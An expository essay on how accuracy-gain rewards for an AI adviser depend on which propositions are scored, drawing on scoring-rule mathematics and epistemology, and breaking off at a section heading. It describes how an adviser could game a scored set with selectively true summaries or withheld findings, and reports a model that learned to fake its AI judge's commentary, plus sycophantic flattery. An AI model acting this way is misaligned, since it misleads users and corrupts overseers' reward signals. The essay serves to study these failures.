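# Choosing and gaming the set of propositions on which an evaluator's accuracy is scored

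## How an evaluator's accuracy is measured and rewarded

Developers who train an AI system to give advice need some way to tell whether the advice improves its reader's beliefs. One possible measure is accuracy. Developers can ask the reader how likely various statements are before and after the advice, compare both sets of answers with the truth, and reward the system for the improvement. The choice of statements matters because the same advice can improve the reader's accuracy on one list and reduce it on another. A system trained against a fixed list may also end up improving its reader's beliefs about that list and little else. Philosophers who study degrees of belief have, for their own reasons, debated which statements to count, and economists know the problem of fixed lists from schools and exams.

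### The adviser and the evaluator

Suppose a city engineer deciding what to do about an old bridge thinks there is about a 50% chance that its deck will need replacing within five years. An AI system reads the inspection records and sends her a summary, and she raises her estimate to 80%. An independent survey then settles the question, and the system's reward depends on how far her estimate moved towards the truth.

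The engineer is the evaluator, the person whose beliefs count towards the score and who judges the adviser's work. Another AI model can also fill this role. The AI system is the adviser. The engineer's 50% and 80% are credences, or degrees of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of a person who is 70% sure of having switched off the gas, and so has a credence of 0.7.

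Many questions have more than two answers. A partition is a list of answers to a question, exactly one of which must be true. For the bridge deck, the partition might be "within five years", "in five to twenty years", and "later or never", and the engineer would divide her credence among the three.

The scored set is the set of propositions on which someone actually measures the evaluator's accuracy. It might contain one proposition about the deck or several hundred about the bridge. Either way, the engineer has beliefs about far more, including beliefs she has never put into words but that the summary may still shift.

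### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades credences against the truth. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce explains that the term comes from economics and gives the example of an employer who docks a meteorologist's pay according to how inaccurate her rain forecasts were. Most of the literature uses one of two rules.

The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), summed over the propositions in the scored set. A credence of x in a proposition adds (1 − x)² to the score if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. Lower scores are better, though philosophers often put a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better.

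The log score is the negative logarithm of the credence that the person gave to the true answer. It does not depend on how the person spread the rest of their credence over the false answers. It is also much harsher than the Brier score at the extremes. Someone who gave zero probability to what then happened receives an infinitely bad log score, as Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, while the worst possible Brier penalty on a single proposition is 1.

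A simpler formula can seem to reward accuracy while actually rewarding exaggeration. Neyman imagines a forecaster who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%, and who earns whatever probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She can expect to earn 0.54 if she reports her real opinion, but 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sunshine.

Plain distance from the truth, without the squaring, also fails as a measure of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three answers, exactly one of them true. A person with a credence of one third in each is off by a total of 4/3, whichever answer is right. A person with a credence of zero in all three is off by only 1. The second person's credences make no sense, since one of the answers has to be true,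 yet they score better than the first person's in every possible case.

Economists and philosophers avoid these results by using a proper scoring rule, under which a person expects the best score by reporting the credences they hold. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the credence someone holds and x the credence they report. Their expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

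Only the first term on the second line depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when x = p. The log score is also proper.

### What the adviser earns

The accuracy gain is the evaluator's score before the message minus the score after it, so a positive gain is an improvement. For the engineer's move from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is calculated as follows.

| Rule | The proposition is | Penalty at 0.5 | Penalty at 0.8 | Accuracy gain |
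|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | true | 0.25 | 0.04 | +0.21 |
| Brier | false | 0.25 | 0.64 | −0.39 |
| Log | true | 0.69 | 0.22 | +0.47 |
| Log | false | 0.69 | 1.61 | −0.92 |

The adviser would lose more if wrong than it would gain if right, which discourages it from moving the engineer's credence on a hunch. Under the Brier score, moving her from 0.5 to 0.8 breaks even, on average, if the deck has a 65% chance of needing replacement. An adviser that puts the chance at 80% can expect to gain 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09. If it moved her to 0.95 instead, its expected gain would fall to about 0.07. On a proposition in the scored set, then, the adviser does best when the evaluator's credence equals its own. The expected gain of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 change in her credence. This is a special case of a result Neyman sets out, that under any proper rule the expected value of new information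 is a kind of distance between the old belief and the new one.

(Neyman's version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors on every possible outcome, "yes" and "no" alike, which doubles the gain to 0.42 and the loss to 0.78. With longer lists of answers, the way someone draws up the list can change more than the scale.)

Paying for the change in a score has a precedent in prediction markets, where traders bet on how a question will turn out. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) describes a design by the economist Robin Hanson in which traders report forecasts one after another. Each trader eventually receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. When these payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the organiser pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts. For the same reason, an adviser that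 sends several messages and collects the gain from each cannot profit by first misleading the evaluator about a scored proposition and then correcting her.

Hanson's traders report their own beliefs, whereas an adviser tries to influence someone else's, mostly by supplying evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market closer to the adviser's situation. It pays traders for submitting evidence as well as for forecasts, on the grounds that a market price shows what the crowd believes but not why. The design also has to deal with traders who might disclose only the part of what they know that suits them, at least where the submitted evidence determines how the market resolves.

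The evaluator should not share in the adviser's payment. If the engineer were also paid for the gain in accuracy, she could increase it by reporting a silly credence at the start and a sensible one at the end. If she needs an incentive, she should be paid by a proper score on each report separately, and the adviser can still be paid the difference between the two scores.

### Honest reports and unscored beliefs

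Propriety gives the evaluator a reason to report honestly. It gives the adviser no reason to care about any belief outside the scored set.

In the bridge example, the adviser can be rewarded even when the engineer's beliefs become less accurate overall. Suppose the only scored proposition is that the deck will need replacing within five years, which is true. In its summary, the adviser describes the deck's corrosion in detail and mentions that the piers passed their last inspection, but not that the inspection was twelve years ago. The engineer's credence that the piers are sound rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but they are not sound. Her penalty falls by 0.21 on the deck and rises by 0.56 on the piers, from 0.25 to 0.81. She is worse off by 0.35 overall, but the adviser still receives 0.21, the same as it would have received for a summary that got the piers right.

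Nobody has broken a rule, since the engineer reported her credences honestly and every sentence in the summary was true. A better scoring rule would not help, because the log score leaves out the piers just as the Brier score does. The sentences about the deck don't even need to be true to earn the reward, as long as her final credence is accurate.

Philosophers have had little cause to worry about the gaming of accuracy scores. Joyce treats a scoring rule as a tool for a third party to assess the quality of someone's opinions, and he stresses that believers do not choose their credences to get a good score. But an adviser rewarded for the evaluator's score chooses its messages to raise that score, so the score becomes a target.

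Scoring an evaluator on a chosen set of propositions can lead to teaching to the test, in which effort goes into the scored questions rather than the knowledge they were meant to sample. A teacher who knows that the exam will cover long division but not fractions can raise marks by dropping fractions, and the marks will then overstate how much arithmetic the class knows. An AI adviser is in the teacher's position, and the evaluator is in the class's. The worry is somewhat greater than in schools, because the adviser's message can leave the evaluator with false beliefs about unscored matters, while the pupils may simply know nothing about fractions.

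### Why reward accuracy at all

There is fairly strong evidence against responding to this weakness by asking evaluators whether they liked the advice instead. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used different instructions to make four versions of one chatbot, including an "objective" version told to put accuracy above agreement and a heavily flattering one told to agree even against the facts. On a test of truthfulness in which a user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version scored 81.9%, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the heavily flattering one 8.7%. Roughly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or had it comment on their emails, and they found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. These people were not rating the answers on the truthfulness test,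 and the policy questions had no agreed answers, so the result does not establish that users rate answers lower for being correct. But a developer who picked the version with the best ratings would have passed over the most accurate one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports both an AI judge's approval of a model's answers and the accuracy of those same answers. In the baseline experiment, the model was trained on mathematics problems and rewarded whenever the judge, a weaker model, accepted its solution. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert commentary written as though it came from the judge, and by the time training was 60% complete, it did this in almost every solution.

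Agreement with the user is no better as a target. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how it does harm. A user proposes a hypothesis, and the assistant produces examples that fit it instead of examples typical of the world. The user takes them for independent evidence and becomes more confident. On this account, even an unbiased user who updates perfectly by the laws of probability goes wrong if they misjudge where the examples came from. A reward for accuracy gain would penalise such an assistant whenever the hypothesis was false and in the scored set.

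Measuring accuracy gain requires knowing the correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues observe that a developer who had them would train on them directly and have no use for a judge. However, developers have correct answers to some questions and want good advice on others. They can reward the adviser on the questions they can check and hope that the habits it learns carry over to the rest. This plan is reasonable, but it makes the scored set a small, unrepresentative sample from the outset, weighted towards whatever is easy to check.

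The closest thing so far to an adviser working under this reward is a language model that Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. The model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, which is the log score with its sign reversed. Band and colleagues do not subtract the reader's score from before reading the paragraph. Subtracting it would not change which paragraph is best, because the model cannot affect that earlier score. It would change the size of the reward, which matters because an adviser should earn nothing for telling a well-informed evaluator what she already knew.

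The scored set in this experiment consists of questions from existing question-answering datasets, which stand in for the questions that readers will later face. The model's writing assignment is one of those questions reworded as an open-ended request, so the model probably has a fair idea of what the reader will be asked. A paragraph makes many claims, but the reward reflects only those that bear on the question. Still, the trained model conveyed its uncertainty better than models fine-tuned for factual accuracy and was about as accurate.

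In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a debater for convincing the judge of the right verdict, but the debater learned slowly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's written reasoning when a second model could use it to predict the first model's answers to altered questions.

In each case, a developer had to decide what the reader, judge or predictor should be right about, and then trained a system to maximize the reward based on that decision. This raises the questions of which propositions should count towards an evaluator's accuracy, and how an optimizer (a system that is good at finding whatever earns the most reward) will affect the evaluator's beliefs once those propositions are chosen.

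## Counting every proposition, and why the partition changes the result

The adviser in the bridge example earned a reward while leaving the engineer worse informed overall, because nobody scored the engineer's beliefs about the piers. The obvious remedy is to score every proposition on which the engineer has an opinion. One school of philosophers thinks anyone's beliefs should be judged this way, even when no adviser or reward is involved. Its arguments are good, but someone must still decide how finely to divide the possibilities, and that decision can change whether the same shift in beliefs counts as a gain or a loss in accuracy.

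### The accuracy-first view

Joyce and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew are the best-known defenders of accuracy-first epistemology, the view that accuracy is the only thing that fundamentally makes a belief good as a belief. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) quotes Pettigrew's claim that accuracy is "the sole fundamental source of epistemic value". On this view, consistency and respect for evidence matter because they help people be accurate.

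Suppose someone is 70% confident that a bridge deck will need replacing and 50% confident that it won't. Their Brier score, summed over both propositions, will be 0.34 if the deck needs replacing and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 60% and 40% would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is lower, and so better, in both cases. Joyce proved that whenever someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences scores better whatever happens.

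Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a related argument for conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. A person who conditionalizes sets her credence to zero in whatever the evidence has ruled out and scales up the rest in proportion. They proved that she can expect this rule to make her beliefs as accurate as possible.

These arguments work only if nothing besides accuracy counts. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) describes someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that the solar system has eight planets and 0.1 that it has one. If being nearly right had value separate from accuracy, that person would have a reason to move the 0.1 from one planet to seven, even though the evidence rules out seven.

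This view leads easily to counting every proposition. If accuracy is good in itself, accuracy about the piers is good in the same way as accuracy about the deck, and evaluators who leave out the piers are letting their own interests decide how the engineer is judged. There is also a technical reason to count every proposition. Schoenfield notes that the argument for obeying the laws of probability needs each one to carry some weight in the score, though the amount doesn't matter. Otherwise, a person could hold any credence in a proposition with no weight and not be penalized.

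### What "every proposition" includes

Counting every proposition requires starting from a list of possibilities. If a question has three possible answers, joining them with "or" gives eight propositions, including one that is certain to be true (some answer is right) and one that is certain to be false (none is). Mathematicians call this collection an algebra. Lewis and colleagues point out that scoring the whole algebra, rather than the three answers, doubles each Brier score and so cannot change which of two sets of credences scores better.

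Something similar holds for any number of answers, n. Let dᵢ be the error on answer i, meaning the credence minus the truth value. The credences add up to 1 and so do the truth values, so the errors add up to zero. The error on an "or" proposition is the sum of the errors on the answers it contains. When we square these errors and add them up over all 2ⁿ propositions, each dᵢ² appears in half of them and each product of two different errors in a quarter. The total is therefore

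2ⁿ⁻² × [Σdᵢ² + (Σdᵢ)²] = 2ⁿ⁻² × Σdᵢ².

The sum on the right is the ordinary Brier score over the n answers. Counting every proposition therefore ranks evaluators the same way as scoring only the partition the propositions were built from, and someone still has to choose that partition.

### A true message that worsens the score

The engineer finds a crack in a girder and considers three explanations: a faulty weld (H1), overloaded lorries (H2) and moving foundations (H3). She gives them credences of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. In fact, the weld is to blame. The adviser sends her an accurate survey showing that the foundations have not moved, which has no bearing on whether the weld or the lorries caused the crack. She conditionalizes, and her credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0.

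| Explanation | Credence before | Credence after | Brier penalty before | Brier penalty after | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, weld (true) | 1/7 | 1/4 | 0.735 | 0.563 | +0.172 |
| H2, lorries (false) | 3/7 | 3/4 | 0.184 | 0.563 | −0.379 |
| H3, foundations (false) | 3/7 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 | +0.184 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | | | 1.102 | 1.125 | −0.023 |

If we treat the rows as three separate yes/no questions, the engineer has improved on the weld and the foundations but got worse on the lorries, and that loss slightly outweighs the two gains. For a given credence in the true answer, the Brier penalty is lowest when the remaining credence is spread evenly over the false answers. The survey raised her credence in the true answer but moved all her remaining credence onto one false answer.

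Now suppose the list had divided the lorry explanation in two, according to whether the overloading happened before or after the city introduced a weight limit, and that she finds these equally likely. Her credences start at 1/7, 3/14, 3/14 and 3/7, and end at 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 and 0. Her Brier score improves from 1.010 to 0.844, even though she has received the same survey and drawn the same conclusion about the weld.

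| How the list divides the explanations | Brier score before | Brier score after | Brier gain | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld, lorries, foundations | 1.102 | 1.125 | −0.023 | +0.560 |
| Lorries split into two equal parts | 1.010 | 0.844 | +0.166 | +0.560 |
| Foundations split into two equal parts | 1.010 | 1.125 | −0.115 | +0.560 |
| All three split into two equal parts | 1.051 | 1.063 | −0.011 | +0.560 |

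Splitting all three explanations equally only shrinks the loss. The loss becomes a gain when the list splits some explanations more finely than others, as most real lists do.

The log score improves from 1.946 to 1.386 on the three-way list, and by the same amount on the other lists. Conditionalizing on the survey multiplies her credence in every surviving answer, including the true one, by 7/4, so the gain is the logarithm of 7/4 however the lorries are grouped.

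An adviser that knew only that the foundations had not moved, and otherwise shared the engineer's opinions, would expect a Brier gain of about 0.30 from sending the survey, because it would think the lorries were probably the cause. But an adviser that knew about the weld and could prove only that the foundations had not moved would lose reward under the three-way list by sending the survey, so it would do better to withhold a true and relevant finding.

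### The case against the Brier score

The credences in this example come from the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who have used cases like it since 2016 to argue that the Brier score is a bad measure of how good someone's beliefs are. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, sets out their argument. In an "elimination experiment", evidence definitively rules out a false hypothesis and gives no information about the others. Scientists often run such experiments and rightly regard them as progress. Fallis and Lewis conclude that any score that gets worse after an elimination experiment measures the wrong thing, and they recommend the log score over a partition.

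That recommendation creates a problem for accuracy-first philosophers. Because the log score depends only on the credence in the true answer, someone certain of all three explanations would receive a perfect score. The log score over a partition therefore can't support Joyce's argument for the laws of probability. Adding up separate log penalties for each proposition repairs this, but the original problem returns because the sum also counts credences in the false answers. In a case Dunn gives, credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.75 and 0 after an elimination, and the summed log score worsens from 2.75 to 2.77.

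Lewis and colleagues extend the argument to the history of science. They assign plausible credences to a well-informed scientist of the time and calculate that scientist's Brier score before and after an experiment.

| Evidence | True hypothesis | Surviving false hypothesis | Eliminated hypothesis | Credences before, in that order | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey on blood flow, early 1600s | The liver aids digestion | It is the seat of the emotions | It continuously produces blood | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67, 0.50 |
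| Semmelweis on hand-washing, 1840s | Microbes cause childbed fever | Particles from corpses do | Bad air does | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 1.66, 1.81 |
| Foucault on the speed of light in water, 1850 | Light consists of photons | It consists of waves | It consists of Newton's particles | 0.04, 0.76, 0.20 | 1.54, 1.81 |
| Michelson and Morley on the ether, 1887 | There is no ether | The Earth drags the ether along | The ether is stationary | 0.04, 0.48, 0.48 | 1.38, 1.69 |
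| Vaccine studies from 1999 | Autism has environmental causes, but not the MMR vaccine | It has no environmental causes | The MMR vaccine is a cause | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.555, 0.562 |

Only Harvey's experiment counts as progress on the Brier score. A defender could reply that the scientists were right to conditionalize, since they could expect to become more accurate, but were unlucky. Lewis and colleagues accept the mathematics but find it absurd to call the Michelson–Morley experiment a mishap. One could also reply that several of these scientists ended up more than 90% confident of something false, but that doesn't apply to the vaccine case, where the highest credence in a falsehood rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. Lewis and colleagues also construct a case with eleven hypotheses in which no falsehood ends up with a credence much above 0.1, yet the Brier score still gets very slightly worse.

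They also consider whether propositions left out of their calculations might reverse the results. For example, Foucault's experiment might have lowered a scientist's credence in other false parts of Newton's theory. They answer that it might equally have raised credence in false parts of the wave theory, and that they see no reason to expect that including such propositions would systematically undermine the cases.

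That seems fair, but their results also depend on how finely they divide the hypotheses they include. Suppose the physicist of 1887 had distinguished three equally credible versions of ether drag, differing in how the effect weakened with altitude. On that list, the same experiment improves the Brier score from about 1.23 to 1.14. This improvement does not vindicate the Brier score, because whether physics made progress in 1887 should not depend on how many versions of a false theory the list includes.

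### Whether the message favoured the truth

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, defends the Brier score by questioning whether elimination treats the surviving hypotheses alike. In the girder example, the survey multiplied the engineer's credences in the weld and in the lorries by the same factor, 7/4, but her credence in the weld rose by 11 percentage points and her credence in the lorries by 32. Fallis and Lewis measure the effect of evidence by the ratio of the new credence to the old. Park argues that the difference between them is at least as good a measure, and proves that the Brier score never worsens when the true answer gains at least as many points as every other answer.

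To show why the ratio can mislead, Park imagines a card drawn from a shuffled pack and a lottery ticket. The card is a heart and the ticket wins. Someone who learns only that the card is not black doubles her credence in this truth, however unlikely the win. If the ticket had a 1% chance, her credence in the truth rises from 0.25% to 0.5%, while her credence that the card is a diamond rises from 25% to 50%. Her Brier score worsens from 1.369 to 1.485. If the ticket had a 50% chance, her score improves from 1.094 to 0.875. Her score improves only when the ticket's chance is above about 15%. Park considers this sensitivity to the ticket's chance a merit, because it is far from obvious that the person is better off when the false alternatives have gained so much more credence than the truth.

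The example weakens the intuition that elimination must always help, but Park's measure also depends on the partition. If the list divides the lorry explanation into three equal parts, each part rises from 1/7 to 1/4, as the weld does, and the survey no longer raises any falsehood on the list by more than it raises the truth. Park explains why the Brier score gives the results it does on a given list, but gives no reason to use that list.

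Park also proves that every strictly proper score improves after an elimination if the surviving answers started with equal credences. (A proper score is strictly proper if no other report does equally well in expectation.) The blog post *Decreasing accuracy through learning* (2021) considers whether rational people should therefore start out with equal credence in every possibility. Its author had claimed in a talk that learning a truth never makes anyone less accurate, but failed to prove it. With credences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in three possibilities, the first of which is actual, ruling out the third raises total inaccuracy over every proposition from 2.44 to 2.56. Starting from equal credences would avoid this, but rational people should not do so, because learning from experience requires them to think, for example, that samples are more likely to be representative than freakish.

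The author also objects to part of Fallis and Lewis's case. They require elimination to improve the score on every partition, including coarse ones that leave out most of what the person believes, whereas the author cares only about the whole set of credences. Anyone who has to score an evaluator on a list is in a worse position, because they will have only a coarse partition.

### Closeness to the truth

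Dunn replies differently to Fallis and Lewis, arguing that a true message can make someone's beliefs worse. Suppose it is Monday, and a person who believes it is Monday or Tuesday also holds many false beliefs of the form "if it is Monday, then such-and-such". When she learns that it is not Tuesday, she infers that it is Monday and draws all the false conclusions. A commenter on the blog post gives a more realistic case. By an extremely unlikely coincidence, everyone in a random sample of people who took a safe drug dies within a week, and almost nobody in the comparison group does. A researcher who learns these facts will reasonably conclude that the drug is deadly. The false belief she gains about the drug matters more than her true beliefs about the sample.

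Dunn's numerical version has three true propositions, A, B and C. A person gives a credence of 0.8 to "B and C, but not A", 0.19 to "A, but neither B nor C", and almost nothing to any other combination. Her credences in A, B and C are therefore about 0.2, 0.81 and 0.81. She then learns that A is true. Her credence in A rises to 1, and her credences in B and C fall to 0.03. Her log score over the combinations improves because her credence in the true combination, "A, B and C", rises about fivefold from 0.003, even though the falls in B and C seem to outweigh the rise in A.

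The Brier score over the combinations gets worse here, as it should, but only by luck. If B were false and her credences were the same, the score would worsen by exactly as much, even though she would have moved from about 0.2 to nearly 1 on two truths and gone badly wrong on only one. A score over the combinations treats every false combination alike, whether it is wrong about one thing or about everything. But false combinations can differ in how close they are to the truth, which philosophers call "verisimilitude".

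Counting every proposition does not reward being closer to the truth, as the philosopher Graham Oddie showed and Schoenfield explains. The person who thinks there are seven planets is right that there are at least six, while the person who thinks there is one is wrong about that. But the person who thinks there is one is right that there are "either one or eight", and right about many other odd propositions on which the person who thinks there are seven is wrong. Over the whole algebra of propositions, the two are right about exactly the same number.

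Getting the expected result requires giving some propositions more weight than others. Schoenfield suggests using propositions of the form "there are at least x planets". The person who believes in seven planets is then wrong about one proposition, and the person who believes in one is wrong about seven. Oddie had argued that no proper score could reward closeness to the truth, but Schoenfield shows that his argument relied on too strong a requirement, namely that a person never lose accuracy by moving credence from a set of falsehoods to the nearest one in the set. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another divides her credence equally between two and four. Both have put all their credence one step from the truth, but the Brier score on the "at least" propositions, where lower is better, is 1 for the first person and 0.5 for the second.

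Schoenfield argues that proper scores are right to reward this kind of hedging. If someone has to bet on a false proposition at odds nobody can predict, her expected loss is half the square of her credence in it. She can therefore expect to lose 0.32 if she puts 0.8 on one falsehood, but only 0.16 in total if she splits that credence evenly between two. For two natural ways of measuring distance, Schoenfield proves that a suitably weighted Brier score favours the person closer to the truth if both people have the same credence in the truth and the closer person's credence is spread at least as evenly over the falsehoods that count.

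The choice of propositions is delicate, though, and those of the form "there are between x and y planets" are less suitable than they might seem. Suppose there is one planet and there could be from one to four. Someone certain of three and someone certain of four are each wrong about six of the ten "between" propositions, so they tie even though three is closer to the truth. This happens because numbers in the middle of the range belong to more of these propositions than numbers at the ends.

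In *Scoring in Context*, Douven shows that how accurate a forecast seems can depend on what the answers mean. Three colleagues each give a credence of 0.4 to C, which turns out to be true. David puts 0.5 on B and 0.1 on A, Emma does the reverse, and Frank puts 0.3 on each. If A, B and C are candidates in an election, it seems right that David and Emma should tie. If they are a student's possible exam grades, David was closest, because a B is nearer to a C than an A is. But the log score still gives all three the same result, and the Brier score over the grades puts Frank first, with 0.54 against 0.62 for the others (lower is better). If we instead apply the Brier score to two yes/no questions, whether the student will get an A and whether she will get at least a B, David comes first with 0.37, followed by Frank with 0.45 and Emma with 0.61.

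Douven proves that a scoring rule is improper if it keeps the three grades and penalises credence in each false one according to its distance from the true grade. Under one version, David would expect a better score from reporting 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306 for A, B and C than from reporting his real credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Douven thinks impropriety is acceptable for some purposes, but an evaluator whose reports determine an adviser's pay should have no reason to misstate their real credences, so the weights have to be fixed before anyone knows the answer.

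Dunn proposes using a proper score that gives heavier weights to the propositions that interest the person or whoever is scoring her. Lewis and colleagues tested this on their historical cases. It works for Semmelweis. His evidence raised a scientist's credence from 0.19 to 1 that doctors' hands carried the disease and left the credence in microbes at 0.01, so the score on those two propositions and their negations improves from 3.26 to 1.96. It fails for Foucault, because Newton's particle theory and the wave theory each get one thing right about light, and the weighted score still worsens from 1.31 to 1.90. It can't be applied to Michelson and Morley, because if there is no ether, there is no question of whether the Earth drags it.

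Schoenfield argues that weighting is consistent with the accuracy-first view, because the weights only express how much someone cares about being accurate on each proposition. Lewis and colleagues reply that accuracy does not determine the weights. They are right, and this removes much of the appeal of counting every proposition, which was supposed to avoid an outside choice of topics. Weighting propositions to account for closeness to the truth brings that choice back.

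### Language dependence

In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller argued that even judgements of closeness to the truth depend on the terms people use to describe the world. His argument applies to plain numerical predictions as well as to credences.

Suppose 100 lorries a day cross the bridge northbound and 100 southbound. Northbound lorries weigh 10 tonnes each and southbound lorries, which come loaded from a quarry, weigh 20. Two consultants predict the traffic.

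| Quantity | Truth | Consultant P | Consultant Q | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound lorries | 100 | 110 | 120 | P |
| Southbound lorries | 100 | 110 | 80 | P |
| Total lorries | 200 | 220 | 200 | Q |
| Total weight in tonnes | 3,000 | 3,300 | 2,800 | Q |

P is more accurate about the traffic in each direction, and Q is more accurate about both totals. The two pairs of quantities contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the other, and the upper and lower halves of the table express the same predictions. An adviser does better to pass on P's report if the developer scores the traffic in each direction, and Q's if the developer scores the totals.

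The same thing happens with credences. Dunn imagines a forecaster who gives a credence of 0.1 to rain and wind together, which is what will happen, and 0.3 to each of the other three combinations. She then rules out a dry, calm evening. Her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, but her credence in "both or neither", which is also true, falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Someone could describe the weather completely by saying whether it will rain and whether "both or neither" is true, without mentioning wind. Her Brier score improves by 0.18 on rain and by 0.18 on wind, but worsens by 0.37 on "both or neither", so she does better overall if scored on rain and wind and worse if scored on rain and "both or neither".

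With two yes/no questions, the Brier score over the four combinations equals the sum of the scores on these three propositions. Scoring the combinations therefore gives "both or neither" the same weight as rain.

Most people would answer Miller that rain and wind are more natural subjects than "both or neither". That is often reasonable, but totals are as natural as directions, and a bridge engineer may well care more about total weight. In Schoenfield's example, a host needs to know roughly how many guests are coming to put out chairs, but needs to know whether the number is even if the party game requires pairs. For the game, thirteen guests is closer to fifteen than fourteen is. This suggests that what the evaluator intends to do should decide which description to use, which leads to importance weights. An adviser's message can also introduce a description the evaluator had never considered,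 so the adviser may have some influence over the terms in which she thinks.

### Duplicate questions

If a developer gives up on counting everything and instead adds up scores over a long list of questions, another difficulty is that two questions that nearly always have the same answer give their topic twice the weight.

In the bridge example, scoring the piers as well as the deck would have turned the adviser's reward of 0.21 into a loss of 0.35. Suppose the list instead includes three questions about the deck: whether it will need replacing within five years, whether it will fail its next major inspection, and whether the city will have to budget for a new one. If these have the same answer and her credence in all of them moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the adviser gains 0.63 on the deck and loses 0.56 on the piers, so it earns 0.07 for the same misleading summary. Each question is fair on its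 own, and this can happen without anyone intending it, since a list compiled from several documents will repeat whatever those documents discuss most.

Scoring every combination of answers largely removes this problem. If the engineer treats the deck and the piers as independent, her Brier score over the four combinations worsens by about 0.65. Asking about the deck twice more adds combinations in which the deck questions have different answers, but she gives those almost no credence, so the result hardly changes. But twenty yes/no questions have about a million combinations of answers, too many to ask an engineer about, so in practice developers will add up scores over a list of questions and have to look for duplicates themselves.

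## Adding, dropping and redescribing propositions

So far, the engineer has had an opinion on every listed proposition both before and after the message. But real messages often change which propositions a reader has opinions about. Suppose the adviser mentions that certain bacteria in river mud can corrode steel piles, which the engineer has never heard before. Before reading the summary, she had not assigned any credence to the proposition that bacteria are attacking her bridge. Afterwards she has a credence of 0.6, so her score after the message has an entry that her earlier score lacks. Messages can also remove opinions, for instance by convincing her that a question she had been trying to answer makes no sense.

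To calculate an accuracy gain in these cases, a developer has to decide what score to give someone who has no opinion on a proposition. Any such score will reward some additions and omissions that have little to do with how well the engineer understands her bridge.

### Phoebe and Daphne

Pettigrew, the accuracy-first philosopher, illustrates the problem by asking which of two people has better beliefs. Phoebe has very accurate credences in one million propositions. Daphne has credences in the same million and in 999 million others, but each of her credences is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate.

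Suppose every proposition is true, Phoebe's credences are all 0.99 and Daphne's are all 0.51. Phoebe's Brier penalty is 0.0001 per proposition and Daphne's is 0.2401. Phoebe wins easily if we add up the penalties, since her total is 100 and Daphne's is about 240 million. But the total can only grow as someone forms more opinions, so each of Daphne's extra 999 million opinions counts against her, even though it leans towards the truth.

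We can correct for this by giving each person a fixed bonus for every proposition on which they have an opinion and subtracting the penalty from it, so that higher totals are better. On a fixed set of propositions, the bonus adds the same amount before and after the message and cancels out of the gain, but it can determine the result when the sets differ.

| Bonus per proposition | Phoebe's total | Daphne's total | Ahead |
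|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −240,100,000 | Phoebe |
| 0.24 | 239,900 | −100,000 | Phoebe |
| 0.25 | 249,900 | 9,900,000 | Daphne |
| 1 | 999,900 | 759,900,000 | Daphne |

A bonus of 0.25 seems natural because it gives a credence of 0.5 a score of zero, so credences closer to the truth get positive scores and those further away get negative ones. It also puts Daphne far ahead.

A similar puzzle arises in population ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if we judge populations by their total wellbeing, then for any population of very happy people there is a better one consisting of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. *Repugnant Accuracy*, by Talbot, gives a version for beliefs. One person is extremely confident of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire. Another has only the faintest inkling of whether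 there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary points in space and time. With enough points, the second person has the higher total accuracy, but Talbot thinks that person's beliefs are obviously not better.

Taking the average avoids this result, since Phoebe's average is better than Daphne's whatever the bonus. But in Talbot's example, someone who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions gets a perfect average. That equals the average of someone who knows everything, and beats that of someone who is extremely confident, but not quite certain, of every contingent truth. Refusing to compare people with opinions on different propositions is no better, because then we couldn't say that the person who knows everything does better than the person who knows one thing.

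Talbot concludes that accuracy on some topics must be worth nothing, or almost nothing. This is a problem for accuracy-first philosophers because, as Schoenfield noted, their argument for obeying the laws of probability works only if every proposition carries some weight.

### When a new concept is an improvement

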